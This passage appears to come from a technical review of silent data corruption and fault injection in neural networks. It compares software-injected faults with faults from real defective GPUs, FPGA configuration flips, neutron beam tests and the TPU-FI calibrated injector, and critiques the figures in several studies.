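Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format because its finished models varied least, even though its runs crashed most often. This ranking suits someone who worries more about a silently damaged model than a crash, but not someone who mainly wants the run to finish.

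Defects that acted in 1% of steps or fewer had no measurable effect on perplexity. Damage appeared at 5% of steps and above, and it varied widely between models. With FP16 and a defect that acted in every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, almost the same as the normal 28.54, but the worst 5% of finished models had a perplexity of 192 or more.

Errors in the weight gradients did surprisingly little harm, given that these gradients are used directly to update the model's parameters. Tyagi and colleagues point out that training averages the gradients over all the GPUs, so the 15 healthy ones dilute the error. The optimiser also smooths gradients over many steps. Errors in a layer's output, or in the gradient passed to the previous layer, spread through the defective GPU's calculations before any averaging.

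*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, by Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, covers intermittent faults, which come and go. Their tool flips a bit in the input of a matrix-multiplication instruction and restores it afterwards. They trained models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU. With a high exponent bit flipped in one calculation of the backward pass, the smallest model's loss after 1,000 steps depended strongly on how often the fault occurred:

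| Share of steps with a fault | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

Faults in the forward pass did much less damage. In longer runs with a fault about every 100 steps, each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps. Repeating the step whenever a detector raised an alarm prevented these setbacks. These fault rates are deliberately much higher than those in production.

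Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied transient faults in two models with about 130 million parameters in *TrainSDC*. Faults in the queries and keys, two of the inputs to attention, barely affected the loss at the time but left the largest difference at the end of training. Most other forward-pass faults caused a larger jump in loss that faded. However, the injections occurred in 1% of steps, and each flipped four bits in each of 100,000 numbers. This is far more corruption than an occasional particle strike would cause, so the study is better evidence about which parts of a model are fragile than about how radiation affects training.

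### Where injected and real defects agree

The experiments consistently show that most training runs survive a defect and a few are ruined. The loss does not reliably reveal the damage: in *LLM-PRISM*, as on the defective machines, the weights could drift far from their normal values while the loss still looked normal. Tyagi and colleagues and Pei and colleagues both found that training is most vulnerable in its early stage.

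With bfloat16, 27% of the smaller model's *LLM-PRISM* runs crashed, whereas Ma and colleagues saw no failures when they trained from scratch on 15 defective machines. These results don't necessarily conflict. The 27% depends on how many runs the *LLM-PRISM* researchers chose to make at each value of r, so it doesn't estimate how often a real defect ruins training. And with only 15 machines, Ma and colleagues could easily have seen no failures even if the true failure rate were as high as about 20%.

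It is less clear whether weight drift matters when the loss is normal. Some *LLM-PRISM* models with nearly normal perplexity scored worse than fault-free models on two language tests. Ma and colleagues found that SDC usually changed a fine-tuned model's answers no more than reshuffling the data did. Testing several fault-free models trained with different random seeds would show how much of the drop in the *LLM-PRISM* scores was due to the faults.

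### Assumptions that real defects break

Many software experiments inject one fault per run. Real defects keep producing errors, so these experiments teach us little about a machine that gets 2.9% of its values wrong. *LLM-PRISM* models repeated errors but assumes that only one GPU is defective, which is reasonable for 16 GPUs. But if one chip in a thousand eventually corrupts data, a group of 10,000 would contain about ten such chips over its lifetime, and several could produce errors in the same run.

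Injectors also tend to spread faults evenly over time. In *LLM-PRISM*, a defect is equally likely to act in every step, whatever happened in the step before. If that probability is r = 0.01, the chance of 450 clean steps in a row is 0.99^450, or about 1%. Machine 13 ran cleanly for its first 450 steps and then began to produce errors. Errors on other machines came in bursts, which fit the assumption just as badly.

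A burst of faults may not always do more harm than scattered faults. Altenbernd and colleagues also tested a fault that lasted nine consecutive steps, and the final loss was 4.35. With about ten faults scattered over the run, the loss was 4.33, and the difference is within the variation between runs. However, the burst came halfway through, leaving 500 steps for recovery, while some of the scattered faults came later.

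The assumption that errors are independent of the workload is the hardest to fix. *LLM-PRISM* keeps r fixed throughout a run, even though the values in a network change during training. A GPU that fails only for certain inputs could work correctly for weeks and then begin to fail when the values enter the range that triggers the defect. Changing the model's width or number format could also start or stop the errors. To reproduce this, an injector would need a rule for how the error rate depends on the kernel and its inputs, and every defective chip could need a different rule.

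### What injection can do that a broken machine cannot

Ma and colleagues did not know which circuits were broken in their machines, so they could not link a type of defect to its effect on training. Xia and colleagues note that experiments on defective machines also cannot control where or when an error occurs. Tyagi and colleagues could control both, which is how they discovered that weight-gradient errors are fairly harmless.

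Researchers also cannot repeat a real defect at will. Ma and colleagues had only temporary access to the defective machines, which the provider planned to repair and return to service. Nobody can re-examine machine 6 to find out why it ruined one fine-tuning run and not another.

The 15 machines are not a random sample of defects either, because they had all failed tests that included training a language model. Defects that disturb such training are probably overrepresented, and defects that pass the tests are missing. These missing defects may be common, since only two of Lei and colleagues' eight faulty machines failed the manufacturer's diagnostic tests. The sample is also small, so one ruined CosmosQA run in 15 is compatible with a true rate between 0.2% and 32%.

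Few researchers could collect a larger sample, because at one corrupting chip per thousand, finding 15 would mean testing about 15,000 chips, some of them for months. All the experiments on real defective machines described here relied on hardware from a cloud provider, Google or ByteDance.

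## Testing the same network by two methods, and correcting software with hardware data

Particle beams and defective machines are too scarce for everyday testing, so most researchers will keep injecting faults in software. To see how far they can trust the results, several teams have tested the same network with a fast method and a more realistic one. Agreement on rankings matters most in these comparisons, because an engineer choosing between two designs can tolerate wrong failure rates as long as the better design still ranks higher.

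### Ranking three protections

Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*, compared software protections against permanent faults in three image classifiers. LeNet5 reads handwritten digits, while MobileNetV2 and ResNet18 sort small pictures into ten classes. The researchers tested each network without protection and with three methods that stop a neuron's output from growing too large:

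- Swap ReLU6 replaces the ReLU function with a version that never exceeds 6.
- Ranger checks the output of each convolutional block and corrects values outside the valid range.
- Adaptive Clipper puts bounds on the outputs and fine-tunes the weights.

They flipped bits at the framework level with a customised PyTorchFI. They used an adapted NVBitFI at the instruction level to hold one bit at 0 or 1, either in a register or at the input or output of an arithmetic unit. They tried every such fault for one chosen thread, 10,496 in registers and 1,536 in arithmetic units.

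A stuck bit does no harm when the correct value happens to match it. Esposito and colleagues therefore counted how often each stuck bit really changed a value, converted the count to an error rate, and flipped random bits in PyTorch at similar rates. With the number of errors roughly equal, most of the remaining difference should come from where the errors occur. At the higher of two error rates (between one bit in a million and one in 100,000), the networks kept this much accuracy:

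| Network | Where the errors were | No protection | Adaptive Clipper | Swap ReLU6 | Ranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | Weights, in PyTorch | 66.6% | 72.5% | 81.6% | 69.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | Arithmetic units | 34.3% | 49.1% | 60.6% | 68.5% |
| ResNet18 | Weights, in PyTorch | 30.7% | 41.3% | 30.6% | 43.9% |
| ResNet18 | Arithmetic units | 67.3% | 50.4% | 71.7% | 42.5% |
| LeNet5 | Weights, in PyTorch | 75.5% | 95.0% | 76.4% | 93.5% |
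| LeNet5 | Arithmetic units | 86.2% | 91.6% | 90.5% | 91.4% |

The two methods ranked the three protections in the same order in three of six comparisons, where chance alone would give one, although Esposito and colleagues conclude that instruction-level injection completely changes the ranking. At the higher error rate, the order reversed on ResNet18. Ranger was the best choice for that network in PyTorch, but with faulty arithmetic units it left the network 25 points worse off than no protection. On MobileNetV2, Ranger moved from last place to first. On LeNet5 the order stayed the same, although barely a point separated the protections at the instruction level. At the lower error rate, the order stayed the same for ResNet18 and LeNet5.

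Some of the individual results are questionable. ResNet18 with Swap ReLU6 scored 65.9% at the lower error rate and 71.7% at the higher one, although more errors should not improve the score. For MobileNetV2, the results section lists Swap ReLU6 as the best protection in PyTorch and Adaptive Clipper as the best at the instruction level, judged by critical SDCs, but the conclusion reverses the two. Two protected versions of MobileNetV2 also have different fault-free accuracies in the two halves of the accuracy table, and those in the second half are identical to ResNet18's, which looks like a copying mistake. The study is good evidence that the choice of protection can depend on the injection level, but it does not reliably show which protection to choose.

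The two methods differ more clearly in crashes. Register faults crashed or hung up to 47.5% of runs on MobileNetV2, while the PyTorch faults never did. Most of these failures came from illegal memory accesses, which limiting a neuron's output cannot prevent.

The instruction-level results don't accurately represent a broken GPU either, because the injector corrupted a single thread, while a real circuit serves many threads. The PyTorch experiments took about 3 hours on a six-node cluster and the instruction-level ones took 96 hours on one workstation, so the times exaggerate the difference in speed between the methods.

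### Fourteen networks on a real accelerator

In *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems*, Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues (2025) at the Politecnico di Torino compared framework-level faults with faults in a working accelerator, AMD's Deep Learning Processing Unit (DPU). AMD supplies the DPU as a finished design for its FPGAs and hides the circuit's details, but a tool called PyXEL can find the part of the FPGA's configuration memory that holds the design. Flipping a bit there changes the circuit itself, and the change lasts until someone reloads the configuration.

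The researchers made 5,000 such flips, one at a time, and ran 14 image classifiers on each altered circuit. Each network classified 500 pictures per fault. Then they tested the same networks and pictures in TensorFlow, with 5,000 single flips in weights and 5,000 faults that held one bit of a layer's output at 1. Averaged over the networks, the faults had these effects:

| Effect on the 500 pictures | Fault in the DPU's circuits | Flipped weight bit | Stuck activation bit |
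|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.07% | 0.13% | 22.76% |
| Only confidence scores changed | 0.28% | 50.14% | 58.02% |
| 1 to 50 predictions changed | 5.92% | 24.51% | 12.68% |
| More than 50 predictions changed | 6.61% | 25.22% | 6.54% |
| Crash or hang | 1.12% | 0 | 0 |

Buccellato and colleagues conclude that framework-level injection tends to underestimate the impact of faults, but that depends on whether one counts all injected faults or only those with a visible effect. Half of all weight flips changed at least one prediction, while only 13.7% of circuit faults changed a prediction or stopped the system, so weight flips made the networks look 3.6 times as vulnerable per injected fault. Among faults with a visible effect, 98% of those in the DPU changed a prediction or stopped the system, compared with 50% for weights and 25% for activations, so weight flips understated the harm by a factor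 of two.

Number formats explain part of the difference. The DPU calculates with 8-bit integers, whereas the TensorFlow networks used 32-bit floating point. Rounding to 8 bits can remove a tiny disturbance, so the test records no effect, while the same disturbance in floating point shifts a confidence score. Many configuration bits also control nothing the design uses, which is the main reason 86% of the flips were harmless.

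A quarter of the bit flips in weights changed more than a tenth of the predictions. This seems surprisingly severe, because only one of the 32 bit positions usually makes a weight enormous when flipped. If the injector chose a layer first and then a number inside it, small layers received more faults relative to their size than large ones, and some of these small layers rescale a whole channel of the network at once.

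The 14 networks responded to faults very differently from one another in TensorFlow but almost alike on the DPU. An engineer who chose the most fault-tolerant network from the TensorFlow results might therefore gain little on the DPU, at least against faults in its circuits. Buccellato and colleagues leave open whether framework-level injection would be a fair approximation for faults that corrupt only stored data.

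The realistic test on the board took only about four times as long as the test in TensorFlow, at 10.5 seconds per trial compared with 2.8. Reconfiguring the FPGA took 9.4 of the 10.5 seconds.

### Single flips against neutrons on Tesla GPUs

When researchers flip a configuration bit, they still choose the fault. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* compares injected faults with those that neutrons caused in two NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, the Tesla K40 and the newer V100. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues ran ResNet and three object detectors (YOLOv1, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN) on the GPUs in neutron beams in England and New Mexico. They published only relative error rates because the absolute rates were commercially sensitive.

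Matrix multiplication makes up 70 to 86% of the operations in these networks, so the team also irradiated GPUs that did nothing else. They sorted the wrong results by shape:

- a single wrong number
- a line, with several wrong numbers in one row or column
- a square, with four or more wrong numbers in a rectangle
- wrong numbers scattered at random

In most cases a single particle had corrupted more than one number. The researchers trace the square blocks of errors to the way a GPU divides a large matrix multiplication. It cuts the matrices into tiles and gives each tile to one core. If a fault sends a thread to the wrong core, or if some threads fail to wait for the others, the whole tile can come out wrong.

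Error-correcting codes do little against this, because they protect stored numbers and not the circuits that schedule the threads. On the K40, where the team could switch the codes off, correction mainly removed single errors and lines, so squares made up a larger share of the remaining errors. With correction on, the critical share of silent errors rose from 8% to 61% for YOLOv1 and from 5% to 25% for Faster R-CNN. Crashes and hangs became up to 30% more common, because the codes stop the program when they detect a double flip they cannot repair.

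The paper also reports that correction made silent errors 21% less frequent for YOLOv1 and 13.6% less frequent for Faster R-CNN. Given the shares of errors that were critical before and after correction, critical errors on YOLOv1 would then have become six times as frequent (0.79 × 61% against 8%), which repairing memory should not cause. The figures make more sense if the rates fell *to* 21% and 13.6% of their former values. Critical errors would then have risen by about 60% on YOLOv1 and fallen by about a third on Faster R-CNN. That would fit the researchers' conclusion that correction removes mostly harmless errors and few of the critical ones.

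### Four ways to corrupt a register

To find out which injected faults resemble those caused by the beam, the team modified NVBitFI and injected 2,000 faults of each of four kinds into YOLOv3 on the V100, in 16-bit and 32-bit floating point. The two standard kinds flip a single bit or replace an instruction's result with a random value. The other two corrupt the results of all 32 threads in a warp, with random values or with zeros. These warp-wide patterns come from register-transfer-level simulations by dos Santos, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues, in *Revealing GPUs Vulnerabilities by Combining Register-Transfer and Software-Level Fault Injection*. Reusing the patterns saves time, since the team estimates that testing one kind of matrix multiplication at the register-transfer level would take 480,000 hours, or about 55 years.

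In matrix multiplication, a single flip always produced a single wrong number. Warp-wide faults produced squares in 95 to 99% of cases on the ordinary arithmetic circuits, and in 69 to 95% on the Tensor Cores. In YOLOv3, the paper gives these vulnerability figures:

| Injected fault | 16-bit | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Single flipped bit | 9.3% | 2.9% |
| Zeros across a warp | 13.7% | 4.0% |
| One random value | 26.9% | 39.0% |
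| Random values across a warp | 45.7% | 50.1% |
| All four combined | 27.6% | 25.7% |
| Neutron beam (critical share of silent errors) | 21% | 27% |

According to the paper, the mixture caused 3.53 times as many critical SDCs as single flips at 16-bit precision and 8.66 times as many at 32-bit, though the rounded figures in the table give 3.0 and 8.9. The gap is smaller at 16-bit partly because a register holds two numbers, so a random flip is twice as likely to hit the highest exponent bit of a number. The researchers take the close match between the mixture and the beam results as confirmation that single flips are unrealistic.

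That match is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the team injected faults only while YOLOv3 processed pictures that had already produced critical errors in the beam. Testing every picture would have taken too long. Suppose a fifth of all pictures are fragile, and a fault changes the detections in 30% of trials on those and 10% on the rest. The rate over all pictures would be 14%, but testing only the fragile ones would give 30%. The comparison between the mixture and single flips is less affected, because both used the same pictures. It may still favour the mixture, since these pictures had proved sensitive to the errors the neutrons caused, and many of those errors affected several numbers.

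The weighting of the mixture matters even more. A plain average of the four kinds of fault gives about 24% in both formats, so the researchers seem to have weighted them roughly equally. The beam data give no evidence that neutrons cause the four kinds equally often. If 80% of faults were single flips and the rest were split equally among the other three kinds, the 32-bit figure would be 8.5%, about three times the single-flip figure and far below the beam's 27%.

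The percentages also seem to measure different things, so a close match between them is partly luck. The beam figure is the share of silent errors that were critical, while the injection figures appear to be shares of all injected faults, including harmless ones.

The direction of the result is much more certain than its size. Neutrons often corrupted blocks of numbers, which single flips in a matrix multiplication never did. On the same pictures, random values across a warp did far more harm than single flips. The value written mattered as much as the number of threads affected, since zeros across a warp were hardly worse than one flipped bit. In NVIDIA's simulation of permanent defects, about half of all wrong values were zeros, so a realistic mixture for that kind of fault could do considerably less harm than one made up mostly of random values.

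### How software can both overstate and understate the danger

These results seem to conflict with ENFOR-SA, where software injection made networks look 5.4 times as vulnerable as simulation of the array did. Both results can be right, because they concern different parts of the same product:

failure rate = raw fault rate × P(fault reaches the software) × P(wrong decision | shape of the error)

The raw fault rate is how often the hardware has a fault of any kind. Errors that reach the software have various shapes. The last probability is an average over these shapes, weighted by how often each occurs.

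Take a hypothetical chip with 10,000 faults per billion hours, of which 10% reach the software. Of these 1,000 errors, 600 corrupt a single number and 400 corrupt a block. A single wrong number changes the network's decision 2% of the time and a block 30% of the time. That makes 12 + 120 = 132 wrong decisions per billion hours, or 132 FIT. On average, an error that reaches the software has a 13.2% chance of changing the decision. Leaving out parts of this calculation gives very different answers:

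| Estimate | Calculation | Result | Compared with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything included | 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.132 | 132 FIT | Correct |
| Assumes every fault reaches the software | 10,000 × 1 × 0.132 | 1,320 FIT | 10 times too high |
| Assumes every error is a single wrong number | 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.02 | 20 FIT | 6.6 times too low |
| Makes both assumptions | 10,000 × 1 × 0.02 | 200 FIT | 1.5 times too high |

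The last of the three wrong estimates is the closest, but only because its two mistakes nearly cancel. Agreement with one beam test therefore does not prove that an injector is realistic. On a chip that masks fewer faults, the same injector could greatly underestimate failures.

Much of ENFOR-SA's gap can come from faults that disappear inside the array. The beam figures for the Tesla GPUs start from errors that had already reached the output, so masking in the hardware doesn't affect them and they depend mainly on the shape of the errors. The DPU experiment contains both effects. Only about 14% of circuit faults had any visible effect, compared with nearly all weight flips, so the software overestimated how often faults have a visible effect. It also underestimated how serious the visible ones are, because visible circuit faults were about twice as likely as weight flips to change a prediction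 or stop the system.

The same product shows when software injection ranks networks correctly. If the chip masks the same share of faults for every network, that share cancels out of the comparison, but it often differs between networks. Suppose software injection gives network A a 4% chance of a wrong decision and network B 2%, but only 5% of hardware faults reach the software while A is running and 20% while B is. The chance of a wrong decision per hardware fault is then 0.2% for A and 0.4% for B, so A is more resilient even though software injection ranks B higher.

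### Measuring the missing factors

Engineers can supply the missing factors from measurements. Bodmann, Oliveira and Rech, in *Accurate FIT Rate Estimation Through High-Level Software Fault Injection*, did this for eight ordinary programs, including two sizes of matrix multiplication, on two ARM processors. A neutron beam gave them the sensitivity of one bit of cache memory. The engineers have to measure this only once per chip. Software injection then gave the probability that a corrupted variable spoils the program's output. For each variable in a program, they multiplied:

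sensitivity per bit × size in bits × P(wrong output) × share of time in use × share held in the cache

One bit of the smaller processor's cache has a cross-section of 1.82 × 10^−14 cm². A 128 × 128 matrix of 32-bit numbers has 524,288 bits. If the program needs the matrix for its whole running time, keeps it entirely in the cache and gives a wrong output after half of all corruptions, the program's cross-section for wrong outputs is 4.8 × 10^−9 cm². At 13 neutrons per cm² per hour, that is about 62 FIT. If the program needs the matrix for only half of its running time, the rate falls to 31 FIT.

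Accounting for the share of data held in the cache made the most difference on the smaller chip. Data that doesn't fit in the cache stays in main memory, which usually has error correction and was outside the beam. For the larger matrix multiplication on this chip, accounting for the cached share cut the estimate from 302 to 31 FIT, while the beam test measured 54 FIT.

Bodmann and colleagues list the estimates and beam results for every program, which makes it possible to count how many of the 28 pairs of programs come out in the wrong order:

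| | Cortex-A5 (simpler chip) | Cortex-A9 (more complex chip) |
|---|---|---|
| Average silent error rate in the beam | 58.7 FIT | 51.0 FIT |
| Estimate from variable size alone | 620 FIT | 88.7 FIT |
| Estimate with time in use and cache share | 71.6 FIT | 37.6 FIT |
| Pairs in the wrong order, size alone | 13 of 28 | 10 of 28 |
| Pairs in the wrong order, all corrections | 2 of 28 | 10 of 28 |

On the simpler chip, the corrections brought an estimate that had been ten times too high to within about 20% of the beam result, and a ranking no better than chance became nearly right. On the more complex chip, the A9, the average improved but the ranking did not, and the average looks good partly because large errors in opposite directions cancel. For the larger matrix multiplication, the program closest to a neural network, the corrected estimate was 70 FIT and the beam result was 1.65. That estimate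 was 43 times too high, while the estimates for most of the other programs were too low.

A further correction, for the number of instructions the chip completes per clock cycle, made the estimates worse on average on both chips. Estimates of crashes were wrong by a factor of a thousand on one chip and a million on the other. Most crashes start in parts of the chip that a program cannot reach, so software injection gives the method nothing to correct. *Demystifying GPU Reliability* applies the same combination of neutron beams, fault simulation and program profiling to GPUs.

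### TPU-FI

A calibrated injector also reproduces the shape of the errors. TPU-FI, which Coelho and colleagues built from their beam tests of Google's TPUs, is the most thorough attempt at this so far. They exposed the chips to neutrons, protons and heavy ions for the equivalent of 104 million years on Earth and more than 1,000 years of a space mission. They turned the rectangular error patterns into fault models and, as Sadati Seyedmahaleh describes, built them into TensorFlow's kernels, so that a layer produces a rectangle of wrong values as it runs.

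Its predicted failure rates were on average within a factor of 1.7 of the beam results. For a network with a true rate of 100 FIT, an error of that size gives a prediction of about 59 or 170 FIT. This is accurate enough to tell a chip that fails once a century from one that fails once a decade, but not to choose between two networks whose rates differ by 30%. The prediction for a single network can also be off by much more than the average, as it was for Bodmann and colleagues' matrix multiplication.

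Coelho and colleagues used the tool to inject six million faults in software, more than a beam test could produce. Fully connected and convolutional layers were more vulnerable than other layers. An error's path through the network also depended on the input, especially in models that use attention, so a test on a few images could miss some of the ways an error spreads. The code is public, and the conference where the researchers presented the work marked both code and data as reproducible. Anyone who can run TensorFlow can therefore use the beam results without booking beam time.

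A beam test shows which errors leave the chip but not which circuit produced them. *The Anatomy of a Misprediction* (Tonetto, Pimenta and colleagues, 2026) aims to connect the errors to the circuits. The team, which includes researchers from the ENFOR-SA and TPU-FI projects, exposed TPUs to neutron and proton beams, simulated hardware faults, and injected errors in software to find out which ones caused wrong predictions. Engineers can decide which circuits to protect if they can trace a wrong prediction back to its source, but not from a list of error shapes alone.

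Simulation can supply the error patterns when no beam is available, as it does for DLAFI and would for NVIDIA's proposed template. These patterns are only as accurate as the simulated design, and researchers still have to measure the raw fault rate on real hardware.

### A calibration belongs to one kind of chip and fault

Error patterns from one chip can be badly wrong for another. On the Tesla V100 GPU, the injected faults that did the most damage replaced numbers with random values. *Reliability of Google's Tensor Processing Units for Embedded Applications* found that most errors caused by neutrons on the small Coral TPU changed a convolution's output only slightly and did not affect the network's decision. An injector calibrated on the GPU would make the same network look much too fragile on the Coral chip.

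Error patterns can differ even within one chip. In the V100 beam experiments, multiplications produced more single errors on Tensor Cores than on the ordinary circuits. If a new version of NVIDIA's software moved a layer between the two, the old calibration would be wrong even though the network and chip were the same. The number format also matters, since single bit flips did three times as much harm to YOLOv3 in 16-bit as in 32-bit.

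Another limit is that TPU-FI's patterns come from particle strikes, so they offer little help with the lasting defects that disrupt large training runs. This is partly why DLAFI exists as a separate tool.

Individual chips of one model can also differ. Memon and colleagues state that the rates from their proton test do not capture variation between devices. They also did not save the network's intermediate results or read back the FPGA's configuration after a failure, and both would have helped with calibration. A team that wants to build a fault injector from beam-test data has to record the complete wrong outputs from the start.

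Even a calibrated injector can reproduce only the errors that appeared during calibration. If a beam test records 1,000 silent errors, a pattern that accounts for one in a thousand has a 37% chance of never appearing (0.999^1,000). Missing such a rare pattern can matter because some errors are more harmful than others. Only about 0.1% of ResNet-50's silent errors on the Coral TPU changed the predicted class, so a missing pattern of that frequency that always changed the prediction would double the rate of critical errors.
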